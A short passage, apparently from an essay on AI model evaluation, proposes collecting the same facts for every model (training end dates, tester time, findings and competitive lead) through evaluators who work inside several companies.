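A better test would need the same facts about every model: when training ended, how long testers had, what they found, and how far ahead the company believed it was. Companies already have most of this information. Evaluators who work inside several companies could collect the dates without revealing how anyone trained a model.
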